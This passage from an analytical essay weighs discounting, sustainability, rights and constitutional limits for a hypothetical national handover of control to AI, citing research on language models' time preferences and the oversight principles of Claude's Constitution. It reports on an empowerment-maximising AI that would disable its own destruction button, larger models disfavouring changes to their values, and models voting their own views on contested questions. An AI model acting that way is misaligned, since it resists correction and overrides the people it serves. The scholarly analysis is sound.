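The people who make such decisions often have shorter horizons than any citizen in these examples. For each decision-maker, the table shows the largest loss at which the fifty-year handover would pass if they weighed it at the rate shown.

| Decision-maker | Yearly rate | Passes if the yearly loss is below |
|---|---|---|
| Planner who allows only for Stern's extinction risk | 0.1% | 5% of b |
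| Voter who counts only their own remaining life | 2.5% | 2.5 times b |
| Company that wants a 7% return | 7% | 32 times b |
| Minister with a one-in-five chance of leaving office each year | 20% | 22,000 times b |

These examples are oversimplified. Many voters care about their grandchildren, and ministers care about their reputations. The company's rate applies to its profits, which would not reflect a country's loss of control. The voter's 2.5% may be too low, because it allows only for the risk of dying. According to *Why wait?* (2026), a review of research on waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those people and animals show.

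Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how short horizons could lead governments to hand control to AI without anyone voting for it. In his account, governments spend on visible crises and neglect slower dangers. They lose the staff who could think about those dangers, delegate more to AI because it is faster, and end up unable to take the work back. In his simulations, the usual safeguards delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but do not prevent it. These dates are weak evidence because they come from assumed inputs. His remedy is more useful than his forecast. He would protect budgets for long-term work from being diverted to crises, and require officials to make some decisions without AI so that they keep the ability to do so.

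### The AI systems' own time preference

Under reversible delegation, people can tell an AI system how much weight to give the future and later change that instruction. After a handover, decisions follow the system's own weighting.

Developers may not have chosen that weighting with society in mind. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, requires a discount factor, and *Why wait?* reports that developers mostly pick one for computational convenience. A factor of 0.99 per step amounts to a discount rate of about 1% a year if a step lasts a year, and 367% a year if it lasts a day.

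Researchers have begun to measure the time preferences of large language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums one to sixty months later. For each delay, they worked out the sum a model valued as much as the $1,000. The results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fit a *hyperbolic* curve, in which a reward after t years has the weight 1/(1 + at), so the discount rate falls as the delay grows. If a is 10%, the rate falls from 10% a year at first to 0.9% after a century. Larger models fitted this curve better than smaller ones.

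Mazeika and colleagues infer that such models put considerable weight on the future. This goes well beyond their evidence, which covers choices about money over five years and leaves out models whose answers were too erratic to give a curve. If the finding did carry over to a system in charge of a country, the system would give weight to the future, but as a hyperbolic discounter it would also make the same reversals as the mixed parliament, planning to protect the long term and then favouring the present when the time came to act.

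Newer measurements make the picture less clear. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that models discounted at between a third and an eighth of the human rate on a standard questionnaire. At the human rate, $100 in six months is worth about $30 now. At a fifth of that rate, which is within the models' range, it is worth $68, and at the British government's 3.5% a year it is worth $98. So the models still discounted much more steeply than the government does.

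Their patience was also unstable. Asking for written reasoning first made a smaller model less patient and a larger one more patient. When the researchers told the smaller model that they would judge the result within one to five years, it still chose money arriving in ten years about half the time. Several leading models avoided this mistake at least 95% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could also change the smaller model's preference directly by adjusting its internal activity while it ran. This more than tripled the odds that it favoured the long-term option, although larger adjustments spoiled its answers.

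*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models' choices between money sooner and money later did not follow any regular discounting pattern. In *EconEvals* (2025), a set of economic tests for AI, models chose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was more patient and more consistent than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the models may have been guessing what the user would want. One model, quoted in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), wrote that it had estimated a typical person's impatience and had no preference of its own, though this explanation may not be accurate.

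Models' questionnaire answers may not predict their behaviour. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used questionnaires to measure how much weight models gave to their own payoff, other players, equality and the environment. The answers did not consistently predict how the models played games in which those aims conflicted. A model's behaviour in one game predicted its behaviour in another better than its answers did. The study did not test patience over decades, but there is little reason to expect questionnaires to predict that better. None of this research shows what discount rate an AI government would have, and it suggests that nobody could currently certify one before a handover.

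Making an AI more patient would not be enough. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four models vote on behalf of a hundred invented Americans. In one condition the models predicted how each person would vote. In another they estimated how each outcome would affect the person's wellbeing over time and voted for the better one. When the models gave more weight to the long term, their votes moved towards expert opinion on questions where experts agreed. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On contested questions the votes moved towards the model's own view. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% in votes cast for the same people. A patient AI government would decide many contested questions, and after a handover the people it decided for could not overrule it.

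*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the explicit aim of keeping people powerful. Such a system would estimate how many different goals each person could achieve, give most weight to those who can achieve least, and add this up over future dates. But the sum still includes a discount factor. If that factor is 0.97 a year, people's powerlessness in a century counts for about 5% as much as the same powerlessness today. The system would ask people to confirm an irreversible order before obeying, but it might also make itself impossible to remove. Heitzig and Potham calculate that it would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because permanently losing its help would leave people less powerful.

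### Chichilnisky's criterion

In 1996 the economist Graciela Chichilnisky looked for a way to rank futures in which neither the present nor the far future could always outvote the other. Her criterion adds a discounted sum to a separate term for where wellbeing ends up in the very long run:

V = θ · ρ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(t) dt + (1 − θ) · lim u(t).

The number θ, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between the two terms. Multiplying the integral by ρ makes the discounted weights add up to one.

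With ρ at 1.5%, the fifty-year handover passes if k is below 112% of b, judged on the discounted sum alone. The limit falls to 90% if the long-run term gets a tenth of the weight, and to 36% if it gets half. So a country can discount the next few decades quite heavily and still give weight to a permanent loss.

But someone has to choose θ, which is no easier than choosing δ. The long-run term also gives no weight to anything that eventually ends. If people lost control for ten thousand years and then regained it, that term would be zero. If humanity will certainly die out one day, wellbeing in the limit is the same whatever the country does, unless the term is redefined to assume survival.

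The criterion may also fail to identify a best plan. Suppose a country delegates control reversibly, gains b in every year that it does so, and suffers a permanent loss only if it never takes control back. Each additional year of delegation adds to the first term without reducing the second. Any date for taking back control is therefore worse than a later one, but never taking it back is worse than doing so at some date.

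### Sustainability and safe minimum standards

A simpler rule is that each generation should leave the next at least as well off as itself. This needs no discount rate, but it doesn't account for how well off later people could have been. The consortium's offer could therefore nearly satisfy the rule even when refusing is much better. In the earlier example where people find control hard to replace (σ = 0.5), accepting leaves people in year 30 about as well off as people are today, while refusing leaves them 1.7 times as well off.

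If the rule instead forbids any fall in wellbeing from one generation to the next, it rules out too much. It would forbid a boom that made people ten times better off followed by a decline to nine times, even though everyone after the boom would be far better off than people now.

*Strong sustainability* requires each generation to pass on certain things, such as a stable climate, because nothing can replace them. If human control over the long run is one of these things, the country must refuse to hand it to AI. Deciding what to protect is hard, because each protected thing limits what later people may trade away, and people attached to their own way of life will want to protect a great deal.

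In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a *safe minimum standard* for resources such as species and soils, which requires preserving enough of them to avoid an irreversible loss. Later versions make an exception when the cost is intolerable. For AI, the standard might require people to keep the power to dismiss a government, overrule the courts' AI systems and switch off the systems that run defence. A country could delegate everything else. This fits the earlier finding that most of the loss may come from a few irreplaceable powers.

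The standard's weak point is its exception for intolerable outcomes. Many would call it intolerable to refuse the consortium's offer if millions of people then died of diseases AI could have cured. Someone would have to decide how many deaths justify a permanent loss of control, which is the kind of weighing the standard was meant to avoid. The standard still puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the handover, and it leads people to ask whether AI could cure the diseases without one.

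### Rights of future people

The political philosopher Simon Caney argues that people hold human rights because they are human, so a right does not depend on when its holder is born. It would be odd to think that a right against torture weakens by 1.5% a year. Greater wealth does not excuse violating the right, so the growth term in the discount rate does not apply either. Caney is mainly concerned with climate change, which threatens rights to life, health and subsistence.

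Whether this rules out a handover depends on whether people have a right to take part in governing themselves. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes such a right. If future people have it too, a boom cannot justify taking it from them, however large b is. Today's citizens might waive their own right by voting for the handover, but they have no authority to waive anyone else's.

The rights approach has trouble when rights conflict and when outcomes are uncertain. People alive now have a right to life, and some will die if the country refuses. Refusing might also leave it open to conquest by a neighbour whose AI systems would then rule it. If every option carries some chance of violating somebody's rights, a strict ban rules them all out. Counting probable violations would allow a choice, but then somebody must decide how a likely violation soon compares with a less likely one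 later.

The right still matters despite these problems. The consortium is offering mainly wealth, and most people think a right to self-government should outweigh other people's enrichment. The argument is much less decisive against an offer that would save lives that could not be saved any other way.

### Binding successors

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but must not burden the next. He calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years. He thought no law, constitution or public debt should bind anyone after that unless it was renewed.

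At the death rate in Bostrom's model, more than half of those who accepted the consortium's offer would die before its thirty-year boom ended, and the losses would fall mainly on people who had no vote. Jefferson's rule would allow only a form of reversible delegation, in which the contract expired unless a new generation renewed it.

Madison replied that some debts benefit the people who inherit them, such as debts taken on to win a war. He also feared that having laws expire regularly would cause fights over power and leave property insecure. He thought people silently agreed to a law if they could repeal it and did not.

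The consortium could use the first of these arguments, since it would leave later people rich, but not the last, because silence is not evidence of consent if repeal is impossible. Madison's practical worry deserves more weight. If AI systems ran hospitals and power stations under a contract that lapsed every nineteen years, the period before each deadline could be dangerous. A permanent right to withdraw, with time to prepare, would protect later people better than automatic expiry.

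Nearly every large decision partly binds the people who come later. People who bury nuclear waste or let a species die out leave consequences that nobody can reverse. A rule against ever binding later generations would be impossible to follow, so a useful rule would limit only decisions that remove people's ability to decide.

Constitutions sometimes bind successors in order to protect that ability. Article 79 of Germany's Basic Law forbids parliament to amend away the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. Such limits can also protect an injustice. Until 1808, the American constitution barred any amendment letting Congress ban the import of slaves.

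A constitutional clause forbidding handovers would itself limit later voters, who might have good reasons to want a handover. But they could still campaign against the clause or replace the whole constitution, as people have often done, whereas after a handover they could do neither.

A milder safeguard is to require repeated approval. Sweden normally changes its constitution only if parliament passes the same text twice, with a general election in between. In the example where each parliament has a 5% chance of accepting, requiring two acceptances in a row would cut the chance of a handover within a century from 64% to about 4%. This assumes that each parliament decides independently. If competition from abroad pushes every parliament the same way, a second vote adds much less protection. Requiring a second vote also delays a good handover by up to one parliamentary term if both votes succeed.

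### British guidance and Claude's constitution

No government has rules for a decision like the consortium's offer. The nearest British guidance concerns money. In February 2026 HM Treasury repeated the Stern Review's conclusion that pure time preference is not ethically defensible where a policy makes large, irreversible transfers of wealth from the future to the present. Officials appraising anything that lasts more than fifty years must therefore repeat the calculation with δ, the rate of pure time preference, set to zero. The difference between the two results is the transfer due to pure time preference. For £1 million of costs a century away, the present value is £51,000 with δ and £77,000 without it, a transfer of about £27,000.

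The principle is good, but the test would do little to stop a handover. Removing δ still leaves the Treasury's 1% for catastrophe risk, and at that rate the fifty-year handover passes the test if k is below 65% of b. The guidance also covers only wealth, and the consortium would leave later people more of it. Freeman and Groom want officials to publish undiscounted gains and losses instead, but these would show the loss of control only if somebody added a row for it.

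AI companies are writing their own rules. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long statement of the character and priorities it wants them to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in that statement, *Claude's Constitution*, that humanity need not get everything about the transition to powerful AI right but does "need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes". For now, they want Claude to put human oversight above even its own ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without anyone knowing, including the model. Claude may object to an instruction, but it must not undermine people with the proper authority who are trying to stop or correct it.

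Askell and colleagues expect to let AI systems do more on their own as trust grows, but regard giving them high-stakes power that nobody can take back as a much larger step. They urge extreme caution about that step and want to avoid taking it now. Their position is close to the distinction between reversible delegation and a handover, and it does not depend on a discount rate. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, larger models were less favourable to future changes in their own values. This gives developers a reason to train models to accept correction, though it does not show that today's models actively resist such changes.

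The drawback is that a model with better judgement than its overseers would still have to defer to them. Askell and colleagues accept this for the current period but set no date for that period to end.

A company is harder to defend as the author of such terms. Anthropic writes the document, can change it, and earns its revenue from the models it governs, so it will have a commercial interest in deciding that it is time for more autonomy. The document covers Anthropic's general-access models but not some specialised ones, and it places no limits on other developers. A national constitution usually restrains the people in power through courts and elections they do not control, but Anthropic mostly restrains itself, apart from whatever the law requires.

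In the company's defence, anyone who trains a model has to give it some priorities, and publishing them lets outsiders object. Askell and colleagues base Anthropic's authority over Claude on its responsibility for the model under current law, not on any special wisdom. That seems a fair basis for deciding how a product behaves, but it does not entitle a company to decide when a society should give up control. A company that promises not to hand over control yet can also drop that promise the next time it revises its published priorities.

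Mazeika and colleagues changed a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, with citizen profiles drawn from American census data. This reduced the model's political bias. A real assembly would have a better claim to speak for the public, but it would still have no members from future generations.
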